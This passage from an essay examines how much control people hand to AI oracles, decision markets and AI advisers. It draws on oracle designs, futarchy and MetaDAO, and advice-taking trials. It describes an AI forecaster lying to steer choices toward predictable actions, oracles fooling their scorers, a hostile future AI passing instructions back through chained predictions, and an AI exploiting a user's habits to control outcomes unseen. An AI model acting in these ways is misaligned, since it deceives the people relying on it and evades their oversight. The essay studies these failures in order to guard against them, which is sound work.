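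*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would learn from a fixed dataset, with no reward that depends on the effects of its answers. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, it could forecast the effects of its own published predictions. If several predictions would each come true if published, separate software would choose between them using written criteria that people can audit and that favor the safer prediction. In the bank example, the software should choose the 10% prediction.

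They support the design with a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument assumes, among other things, that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of accuracy, and it doesn't cover people who misuse an honest system. Neither proposal tries to stop answers from influencing people, and Heitzig regards that influence as the reason to consult an oracle.

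### Short lists of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can give only answers from a fixed, approved list. It has no erasure event, so people always see the answer and can react to it.

For example, the operators could list the companies on a stock exchange and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. If the oracle's choice ranks *r*th out of *N* companies, the reward could be (*N* − *r*)/(*N* − 1), which is 1 for first place and 0 for last. The oracle receives its reward before the next question and gains nothing from later ones, so it has no reason to give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

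The design works best on questions that are *top answer preserving*, which means that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. "Which of these towns will get the most rain tomorrow?" meets the condition, because rain doesn't depend on forecasts. Questions about companies may or may not meet it. Suppose the 26 companies would earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0, and the oracle has to name the one that will earn the most. Naming a company attracts customers and raises its profit by a fixed amount:

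| Extra profit for the named company | Companies that would come first if named |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 4 |
| 30 | 26 |

With an extra profit of 0.5, only the company that was already in the lead can win, so the question is top answer preserving. The oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle. With an extra profit of 3.5, four different answers earn the full reward, so the question is not top answer preserving.

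With 30, whichever company the oracle names will win, so the oracle determines the outcome. The operators would see a perfect record of correct predictions and might conclude that the oracle understood the market well. The short list wouldn't prevent this, because it keeps out dangerous messages but still lets the oracle pick any company on it as the winner. To know whether a question is safe in this respect, the operators need some idea of how people will respond to the answer, and they may not find out until they have asked it.

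### Questions that a machine can score

The counterfactual oracle gives useful answers only if the automatic system can properly score the ones nobody reads. If doctors ask whether a new treatment will work, they must commit to testing it after an erasure event, without having seen the prediction, so that the system has a result to compare with the answer.

Erasure events also deprive the operators of some of the answers they wanted. Holtman's version avoids this by moving the erasure into the AI's model of the world, where people always see a blank screen. The AI then has to predict how people behave after a blank screen without having observed it. Holtman suggests it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to some unrelated question, which would have been as uninformative as a blank screen.

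Both versions have a problem if people turn to a second oracle when the first one's answer is missing. Suppose the second oracle predicts a profit of 6 and investors read that prediction. The company then earns 7.8, so the first oracle gets its best score by predicting 7.8. In an ordinary round, investors read that figure and the company earns 8.88. Adding more backup oracles would push the first prediction towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling value that the design was meant to avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that nobody ask another oracle the same question after an erasure event.

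The low-bandwidth oracle can handle less precise questions because people may score its answers themselves. For example, they could ask it which research project to fund, fund both its suggestion and a randomly chosen project, and later reward it according to how much better its suggestion did. They can judge the projects' success entirely subjectively.

### The contest for good questions

*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be safe and useful to ask either kind of oracle. In June 2020, Armstrong awarded the $350 prize for the counterfactual oracle to Wei Dai, a regular writer on AI safety. The best questions suggested for that design were about what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves.

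One such question was which posts would be the most popular on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during a future period if nobody saw the oracle's answer. After an erasure event, software would compare the predicted posts with the real ones. When the answer was not erased, researchers could read the predicted posts without waiting for someone to write them. The answer would be long and detailed, but it would resemble what people were going to write anyway.

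Readers of the contest page pointed out that the oracle might learn to fool the software that compares the posts, or that a hostile AI might have written some of the posts it predicts. Another entrant suggested asking for the message you would most want to send yourself from a week in the future, but warned against linking such messages together. If each message could include predictions from a later oracle, a hostile AI built years from now could pass instructions back to the present. The discussion produced a partial remedy in which everyone stops using oracles for *N* days after an erasure event for a question about the next *N* days. That would break the chain, but it wouldn't help if the hostile AI appeared within the period of a single question.

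In a further entry, the oracle would predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and a machine would carry out the recommendation automatically. The committee could recommend asking the oracle more questions, so the system could keep going and build up complex behaviour. Every query would still be a prediction about people, and the oracle would still get no reward for steering them, but nobody would decide whether to act on its answers.

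## Counterfactual forecasts: markets that choose between actions

The officials in the Covid example could ask for one forecast with social distancing and another without it, then choose the option with the better predicted outcome. Decision markets formalize this procedure, with human traders making the forecasts instead of an oracle. Economists and computer scientists have studied these markets for more than twenty years, and many of their findings also apply to an AI forecaster.

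### One market for each action

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as one conditional market for each available action, plus a decision rule for choosing an action based on the final forecasts.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The manager opens one market on whether developer A would finish on time and another on developer B. Suppose each contract pays $1 if the developer finishes on time, and the final prices are 70 cents for A and 80 cents for B. The manager hires B and refunds everyone who bet in A's market. Bets in B's market stand until the deadline.

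The economist Robin Hanson described such markets in a 1999 article. By his account in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he soon began to use the word "futarchy" for the same idea applied to government.

Every answer in a decision market is a forecast, but acting on a series of them can carry out a complicated plan. *Using betting markets to make decisions* describes how to play chess this way. On each turn, people bet on which move is most likely to win, the player makes the move with the best odds, and everyone who bet on another move gets their money back. The forecasts determine every move, even though nobody asked for a strategy.

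*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that the asker can handle a long list of options by splitting it in half, comparing forecasts for the two halves, keeping the better half and repeating. With 1,024 options, that takes ten comparisons. Someone choosing lunch, for example, could choose the cuisine first, then the restaurant, then the dish.

Asking for a forecast of every action and taking the action with the best forecast is therefore a form of planning. How much control the asker delegates depends on the rule for using the forecasts. The river manager can overrule the four damage estimates, but if a script opens whichever gate has the lowest estimate, the estimates alone determine which land floods.

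### Steering towards the worse action

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.1 and action B with probability 0.5. An AI forecasts each action's chance of success, and the asker takes the one with the higher forecast. The operators penalise the AI by the squared error of its forecast, but only for the action taken, since nobody finds out whether the other would have succeeded.

| What the AI reports | Action taken | Real chance of success | Expected penalty |
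|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.1, B 0.5 (the truth) | B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A 0.1, B 0.05 | A | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A 0.6, B 0.5 | A | 0.1 | 0.34 |

The AI does best by giving a falsely low forecast for B. The asker then never tries B, so the lie is never penalized. A falsely high forecast for A would also get A chosen, but the AI would then be penalized for the lie once A was tried.

The AI gains by steering the asker towards whichever action is most predictable, and has no preference for failure as such. If A succeeded with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, the AI's expected penalty would still be 0.09, and it could get that penalty by telling the truth. In the 0.1 case, the operators would have trouble noticing the steering, because A does work about one time in ten, as the AI predicted.

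As Hudson explains, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the asker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a single forecaster will reveal which action is best. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so they don't require the asker to spell out which outcomes are good.

Traders in a decision market have a slightly different reason to lie, since they earn money by improving on the current price. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she only corrects the price for A, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she also pushes the price for B below 70%, the manager hires A, even though she thinks B is more likely to finish on time, and she can expect a profit from her correction.

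### The price of honest forecasts

One remedy is to give every action some chance. Chen and colleagues divide the score for an action by the probability $d_a$ with which the asker takes it:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{(\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2}{d_a}$$

Suppose the asker takes the better-looking action 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. An honest AI expects a penalty of

$$0.95 \times \frac{0.25}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{0.09}{0.05} = 0.34$$

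The probabilities cancel out, so the AI can't reduce its penalty by changing which action is more likely. Reporting 0.05 for B now adds (0.5 − 0.05)², or about 0.20, to the expected penalty.

Chen and colleagues proved that these markets can give strict incentives for honesty only if every action has some chance of being chosen. If the asker will never take a particular action, two experts who disagree only about that action must get the same scores, whichever of them is right.

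In this example, the asker's chance of success falls from 50% to 48%. Making the worse action rarer would shrink that drop but raise the stakes of the scoring. If the asker takes an action one time in 1,000, the operators must multiply its score by 1,000, and their possible losses grow without limit as the chance approaches zero. The asker must also be willing to take the worse action. The river manager, for example, would have to flood the village occasionally to keep forecasters honest about flooding it. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and that an AI would need huge amounts of training data to learn from very rare actions.

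*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the lottery by scoring forecasts of something people can observe whichever action they take. For example, the manager could give both developers the same short test and reward forecasts of how well they do. But the test might be a poor guide to who will finish on time.

Another approach is to stop asking for forecasts. In a design by Oesterheld and Conitzer that Hudson summarises, the expert chooses the action and receives a reward proportional to how well it turns out. If success is worth $100 to the asker and the expert gets 1% of that, choosing B earns 50 cents on average and choosing A earns 10 cents, so the expert does best with B. The asker must value every outcome in advance, which is often difficult. The method can also fail if the outcome changes what the asker wants or how honestly the asker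 can report it, and the asker loses the estimates that would have helped check the advice. This remedy solves a problem with counterfactual forecasts by moving up the usual order of query types to a recommendation.

Hudson's own remedy keeps the forecasts but has two or more AIs compete. With two, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so the scores always add up to zero. For each action, the asker believes the more favourable of the two forecasts. In the example with A and B, this has the following effects:

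| Reports on B (both AIs report 0.1 for A) | Action taken | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.5 | B | 0 and 0 |
| One says 0.5, the other 0.05 | B | About +0.20 for the honest AI, −0.20 for the other |
| Both say 0.05 | A | 0 and 0 |

If both AIs understate how good B is, either of them can gain by switching to the truth. Steering the asker towards a predictable action no longer helps, because it makes the rival's forecast more accurate too. Hudson also proved that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can give forecasters this incentive to tell the truth.

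Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A network trained only on its own accuracy learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions. Its forecasts became less accurate across all the actions, and the benefit to the user stopped rising. With competitive training, accuracy and the benefit to the user both kept improving. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters never do. In the experiment, though, the method also worked when the competing forecasts differed.

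These scoring rules work only if the forecaster cares about its score. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out payoffs from outside the market. A trader whose company will profit from A, or an AI that wants A for some other reason, may accept a bad score to get A.

The missing outcomes also make it hard to identify bad forecasters by their results. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a government that acts and an opposition that recommends alternatives. The public sees only the consequences of the government's actions. If both sides choose at the same time, an average of suitable scores can eventually show which side is better informed, but no such scoring test works in general if one side can respond to the other's choice.

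Even a test that works can do harm, because a government that wants to pass it may choose differently from one that wants good results. When the two sides choose simultaneously between two actions, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and achieve more welfare than tossing a coin, which achieves half of the best possible welfare.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A decision market can mislead even if every trader is honest. Bets on an action A are refunded if the asker chooses something else, so their price depends on what happens *when* the asker chooses A, which may differ from what happens *because* the asker chooses A. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this argument against futarchy in 2015, and the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight revived it in 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*.

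Dynomight imagines two markets on Tesla's share price, one that counts only if the board fires Elon Musk and one that counts only if it keeps him. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and might wreck the company to hurt him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, so traders expect a low share price. The forecast price would then be higher if Musk stays, which would seem to be a reason to keep him, even though traders think replacing him would help.

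Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that this problem remains even if prices make the decision, so that the decision reveals nothing about the chair. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin.

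Coin A is slightly better, but traders will pay more for coin B if they expect someone to discover before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and they will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about B 24 hours before the close. According to Dynomight's account, quoted in Hanson's reply, traders bid B far above A before the reveal, but the final prices were right. Dynomight then proposed a version in which the market might close before the truth is revealed. Each day, the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes; if it is 2, the organiser reveals the truth about B; otherwise, nothing happens.

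We can work out a fair price for B by imagining 200 such markets. In about 100 of them, the market closes before anyone learns the truth. The organiser flips B in each of these because it has the higher price, and gets heads in 59. In the other 100, the truth comes out before the market closes. B turns out to be the winning coin in 59, and traders who bet on B get refunds in the other 41. Bets on B therefore stand in 159 markets and win in 118, so a contract on B is worth about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A.

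Choosing B does little harm here because the coins are almost equally good. But by the same calculation, a trick coin with only a 43% chance of being the winning kind would still sell for slightly more than 60 cents. In half of the markets, the organiser would flip it without knowing which kind it was, giving up a 60% chance of heads for a 43% chance.

Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions. He blames the bias on new information that comes out after traders set a price but before someone decides. To avoid this, he would let insiders trade and would announce the time of the decision just beforehand. If nobody knows when the decision will come, each possible time could have its own market with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait.

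Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can make traders always bid their true beliefs if a low final price cancels their bets. This is close to Chen and colleagues' result, and randomisation avoids the problem in both cases. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. This does less harm than adopting bad proposals at random, and he expects it to give good estimates of what happens without a change. Estimates of what happens with the change could still be biased.

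Dynomight and Hanson mostly disagree about how often the problem will matter in practice. Dynomight would treat market prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence among several. Hanson thinks that careful timing can usually prevent the bias, and that the bias rarely reverses the market's advice. In his own worst-case example, however, the bias makes the market favour keeping a chief executive whom the company should replace.

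Dynomight's argument is most convincing when officials consult a market and then decide using what they privately know. For that case, Hanson mainly advises letting the market decide directly or having the officials trade on everything they know. Either way, the forecasts become more reliable because the officials give up some of their freedom to depart from them. A counterfactual forecast may therefore be least trustworthy when officials delegate the least control over the decision.

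Proposers can also exploit the timing of a decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post from August 2026, describes a $600,000 advertising campaign that has a 20% chance of including a valuable partnership. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the partnership and $100,000 without it, so it loses $280,000 on average. If traders expect to learn about the partnership before the decision, they may price the campaign as if it included the partnership, and it can pass before anyone knows whether it does.

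Accurate forecasts don't protect against threats. In another example from the post, a firm asks for a $500,000 grant in return for services worth $100,000 and threatens serious damage if refused. The market correctly predicts that paying is better than refusing, so the firm gets the grant. The post recommends that human reviewers reject such proposals before trading starts, but those reviewers could then block good proposals or let their own bad ones through. One reader replied that the danger may be mostly theoretical, because traders would expect one successful extortion to lead to more and would mark the price down heavily.

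### MetaDAO

MetaDAO is an online organisation that runs on the Solana blockchain and uses markets to decide on its proposals. The price of its digital token, META, stands in for the organisation's success. Each proposal has a "pass" market and a "fail" market in META. According to Delphi Digital, trading normally lasts three days, and a proposal passes if META's average price in the pass market is at least 3% higher than in the fail market.

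In July 2024, the founders proposed selling a couple of million dollars' worth of META to pay for engineers, an office and other costs. cryptonewz (2024) reported prices of $435 in the pass market and $386 in the fail market, a gap of about 13%, and the sale went ahead.

The traders were less willing in October 2025. Two venture capital firms, DBA and Variant, wanted to buy $6 million of META at a discount of roughly 30%. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reported that the market rejected the deal on 13 October after about $879,000 of trading. META's price then rose by more than 16%. The rise fits the traders' view that the deal was bad for holders, but the report also credited the recent success of another token sale on MetaDAO's platform, and nobody can observe what META would have been worth if the deal had passed.

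The same month, the market approved another proposal to sell up to 2 million META privately and disclose each transaction within 24 hours. The sale raised $10 million, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. Traders therefore controlled how MetaDAO raised money, but only by accepting or rejecting terms that someone else had written.

These markets have also overruled the people who run the organisation. Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* describes how a proposal to destroy some of MetaDAO's tokens passed against the team's wishes. At mtnCapital, a spin-off fund, the market approved closing the fund and returning the money to investors. By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 such organisations, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*.

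MetaDAO's rules only partly follow Hanson's advice. The markets make the decision directly, as he recommends, but he also recommends measuring prices over a short period, and much new information can emerge during MetaDAO's three days. The people behind MetaDAO have also kept some control. Blockworks reports that any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel proposals, a power meant for cases where a proposal or team cannot otherwise proceed. The same group can also upgrade the software that runs the markets.

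## Recommendations: trials of people taking AI advice

MetaDAO's keyholders can cancel a proposal that the markets have approved, and the river manager can refuse an AI's recommendation to open the gate. But they may approve whatever reaches them, which would leave the decision to the markets or the AI. In several trials, people received AI advice that they were free to ignore. They often moved towards the advice, but usually only part of the way, and the share who say they followed it is a poor measure of how much control they handed over.

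### Formal and real authority

Economists ask the same question about bosses and subordinates. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss must choose among projects that look alike, some of which would be disastrous. She and her subordinate each try to find out what the projects would bring. If she succeeds, she picks her favorite. If only he succeeds, he proposes his favorite, and she approves it because a blind choice could turn out much worse. He then has real authority, even though she could have overruled him.

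If the boss learns the facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, the subordinate decides 72% of the time, the boss decides 20% of the time, and nothing happens in the other 8%.

Counting approvals would overstate the subordinate's real authority. Suppose he and his boss prefer the same project three times out of four. She approves all of his proposals when she knows nothing and 75% when she knows the facts, or 95% overall. But he has real authority over only the 80% he makes when she knows nothing. If she always learned the facts, she would still approve 75% of his proposals, and he would have no real authority.

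Someone who asks an AI for a recommendation or approves an AI agent's actions is in the position of a boss with a subordinate. They keep formal authority, but how much real authority they keep depends on whether they can judge the advice for themselves. Aghion and Tirole point out that a boss with too many decisions or too little time learns less about each one, which shifts real authority to the subordinate without any change in the rules.

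### Weight of advice

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how far people move towards advice. A person makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then has a chance to revise. The weight of advice is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final choice} - \text{first choice}}{\text{advice} - \text{first choice}}$$

Suppose the river manager plans to open a gate by 40 cm, an AI recommends 60 cm, and she settles on 45 cm. She has moved 5 of the 20 cm, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she followed it completely. If the AI had also recommended 40 cm, the formula would divide by zero, so it can't measure how much weight people give to advice they already agree with.

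*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Averaging two independent, honest estimates usually improves accuracy, so moving halfway would often be sensible, but people generally move less than that because they give their own opinion more weight.

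It is harder to measure how closely people follow advice about a pension than advice about a single number, because a saver can follow some parts of a recommendation and not others. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, adapted the formula to account for this. In spring 2024, they asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Each person then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their choices. Their bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20) depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

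After seeing the advice, 81% of people changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. The average weight of advice was 0.51 among people who made changes and 0.41 among all participants.

Even 0.41 may overstate the effect of the advice, because a saver who was about to take more risk anyway would appear to follow advice to do so. To address this, Choi and colleagues randomly gave people one of two recommendations. One, from GPT-4 Turbo, put 60% of the money into high-risk products, and the other, from GPT-4o, put 20% there. The savers knew that an AI had written the advice but not which one. Because the assignment was random, both groups should have made the same changes on average without the advice, so any systematic difference between their final portfolios must come from it.

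| Feature of the portfolio | Gap between the two recommendations | Gap between the two groups' final portfolios | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in high-risk products | 40 percentage points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| Number of products held | 3 | 0.8 | 28% |

Across the whole portfolio, people's final choices differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. The advice changed how much risk people took, but it had no detectable effect on the return they could expect for that risk. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation also made no detectable difference.

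This experiment varied the content of the advice, so it measures delegated control more directly than a count of people who took the advice would. The savers handed over a substantial part of the decision but kept most of it. The 37% applies to two particular recommendations in a task with small rewards, and people might respond differently with their actual pensions.

### What people say and what they do

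A much higher figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK chat with GPT-4o for 20 minutes (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed a hobby or interest. When the researchers followed up two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

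The researchers used a language model to rate the main advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take. More than 60% of people said they had followed advice with high or very high stakes, and the researchers found no clear relationship between the stakes and how often people followed the advice. But very few conversations fell into the top category, and most people discussed fairly minor matters.

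Following the advice did not bring a lasting benefit over chatting about a hobby. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had lower well-being than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the second session. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the control group. Those who followed it may simply have been more motivated to change something in their lives.

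In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Trying a new board game could therefore count as following advice, just as asking for a different job could. The 16-point gap between the groups is hard to interpret because they received different amounts of advice about different subjects. Neither group shows what people would have done about a health problem if they had never asked GPT-4o.

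Nobody observed what participants actually did. Some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The percentage also doesn't measure how much of the advice they followed.

Two other results suggest that the advice had some effect. The researchers gave GPT-4o access to personal details in a random half of the conversations about problems, which raised the share of people who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were also more likely to report following advice that surprised them, which is hard to explain if they were only describing what they already planned to do. The second result is a correlation, though, and surprising advice may be easier to remember.

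In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded a decision about real money instead of relying on self-reports. Each decision-maker entered a lottery for £97 and chose in advance how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers.

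| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. People can therefore think highly of advice without detectably changing what they do.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The results are consistent with talking to the chatbot lowering average donations by up to £10 or raising them by up to £1, compared with deciding alone. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Two people cut their planned donations by £73 and £96 after talking to the chatbot, although they might have changed their minds anyway.

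The chatbot may have had little effect because it mostly agreed with people. It affirmed what they planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and it never challenged them outright. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. In conversation, it adjusted its advice to the person asking. When the researchers instead asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

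### Adapting a treatment plan

In the pension experiment, people could move part of the way towards a recommendation. But doctors often have to choose between distinct treatments, and a researcher who records only whether they accepted the advice can miss other ways it affected them.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treating it have to balance fluids against drugs that raise blood pressure. Each physician read four to six difficult cases based on real patients and chose from 14 to 16 treatment plans, which five experts had already rated. The AI recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among similar patients in hospital records.

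Without advice, physicians' plans matched the AI's recommendation 8.0% of the time. When physicians saw the recommendation, this rose to 26.8%. About 19 of those percentage points were therefore due to the advice, and the other 8 would probably have happened anyway.

The advice also affected physicians who didn't copy it. The researchers arranged the plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and blood-pressure drugs along the other, and looked at plans one step away from the recommendation, such as one with the recommended amount of fluid but an added drug. When the AI's advice was poor, physicians chose these neighbouring plans 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice. When the advice was good, they chose neighbouring plans less often than physicians without advice. The increase after poor advice was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the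 effects of poor and good advice was.

These adjustments helped. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose one of the best plans 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Physicians without advice did so 47.1% of the time, and the study couldn't establish that seeing a recommendation improved on that rate. A few physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case or reassess it, so a recommendation can sometimes prompt people to use their own judgment instead of replacing it.

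Other physicians saw two or three options to consider, or a list of treatments to avoid. These softer forms of advice don't guarantee that people delegate less. Physicians who saw options to consider relied on them about as much when the options were poor as when they were good. When the AI wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

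### Advice to the patient, decisions by the doctor

An AI can also affect a decision without advising the person who has the right to make it. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues studied this at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. After patients booked an appointment online, about a day ahead on average, the hospital randomly gave half of them a link to a medical chatbot. The main comparison covered 11,666 visits to the same group of doctors.

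Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access, and most conversations were a single exchange. Even so, offering access reduced the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. If the offer had no effect when patients didn't use the chatbot, these changes came entirely from the 17% of visits before which they did. Dividing by 0.17 gives a fall of about 27 points in prescriptions and a rise of about 16 points in tests for those visits.

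Both changes matched what the chatbot told patients. It cautioned them in 70% of its mentions of general medicines, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself, mentioning medicines in 59% of its replies, while patients mentioned them in 11% of their messages.

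The doctors still signed every prescription. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' own medical knowledge, and weaker among those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. Doctors didn't change how they treated patients without access to the chatbot, and their practice returned to normal when the experiment ended. So the chatbot seems to have worked by changing what patients said or asked for.

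Adherence would be a confusing measure here because the chatbot reminded patients to follow their doctors' recommendations. A patient who did so was also following the chatbot's advice, even if the conversation had changed what the doctor recommended. Patients with access to the chatbot said they were less likely to comply with their doctor's advice, but only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with access were less likely to respond.

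The trial compared having access to the chatbot with not having it, so it can't fully separate the effect of the chatbot's particular advice from the effect of arriving better prepared. The researchers later sent the patients' opening messages to six other language models. All six recommended tests freely, but the share of medicine mentions that were recommendations without a caution ranged from 10% to 56%. A different model might have had a different effect on prescriptions, but nobody has tested this.

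### Who keeps checking

Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that people who know little about a decision will approve whatever an informed adviser proposes. But people can badly misjudge what they know. In the pension experiment, 27% of savers believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one. Only 3% were right. Savers who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for the others. The researchers asked about these beliefs after the decision, so some savers may have been justifying their choice.

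Overload doesn't always lead to automatic approval either. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. It advised one group on every decision and the other on only a random subset. The quality of the advice was the same for both groups, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

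People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the AI's advice as they made more decisions, even though the advice was always appropriate. They accepted more when the AI sometimes stayed silent, whereas people who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less. The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own opinion.

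This is compatible with Aghion and Tirole's model because the two people have different alternatives to following the adviser. The model's uninformed boss has no good alternative to approving the proposal. Someone who feels like an expert can return to their own first choice, so when they tire of checking advice, they ignore it rather than accept it. Their confidence may be misplaced, but it still limits how much of the decision the AI controls.

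### From adherence to control

The 75% in the UK trial and the 37% in the pension experiment measure different things. If everyone moved a third of the way towards any recommendation they received, everyone could truthfully say they had followed some of the advice, but only a third of the difference between two recommendations would show up in their final choices.

The donation result is harder to reconcile with the pension result, because both experiments recorded choices with money at stake. One likely reason for the difference is that the pension recommendations were fixed in advance, regardless of what each saver had chosen. The donors talked with a chatbot that mostly affirmed their plans, which left less disagreement to resolve. Another possible reason is that people know how generous they want to be, but few know how to divide a pension among eleven products. The donors may have been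 closer to Aghion and Tirole's informed boss, and the savers to the uninformed one.

Stakes could explain some of the variation, but these trials don't show how. In the UK trial, people chose what to discuss, and their conversations shaped the advice. The physicians judged written cases, not real patients. The hospital trial recorded real treatment, but it measured the combined decisions of patients and doctors rather than how closely anyone followed the chatbot.

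Adherence can show that people are willing to act on advice, especially when the adviser doesn't know what they already want. But it can't establish how much control they have delegated. Suppose the river manager tells an AI which gate she prefers, it always recommends that gate, and she always opens it. Adherence is 100%, but the AI has no control over which land floods.

Suppose she distrusts the AI and always opens the gate after the one it recommends, or gate 1 if it recommends gate 4. Her adherence is zero, but the recommendation still determines which gate she opens. An AI that knew her habit could flood any channel by recommending the gate before that channel's. She would look fully independent in a log of accepted and rejected advice, but randomly varying the recommendation would reveal the AI's control within a few trials.

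## Step-by-step plans: the dispute over a plan to cure cancer

The river manager can check a recommendation by thinking about one gate. If she asks for a two-day schedule, she has to judge a series of openings and closings before she knows what the river will do. AI safety researchers have argued about requests for multi-step plans since 2012, often using the example of asking an AI for a plan to cure cancer. One side thinks the plan is fairly safe as long as people decide whether to carry it out. The other thinks most of the danger arises earlier, when the AI chooses the plan.

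### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for plans in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about AI far more intelligent than people. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute assumed any such AI would be an agent and ignored what he called tool AI.

Both kinds of program first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and other high-scoring actions. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program may misinterpret a request, but it has no goal that it could achieve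 by tricking the driver.

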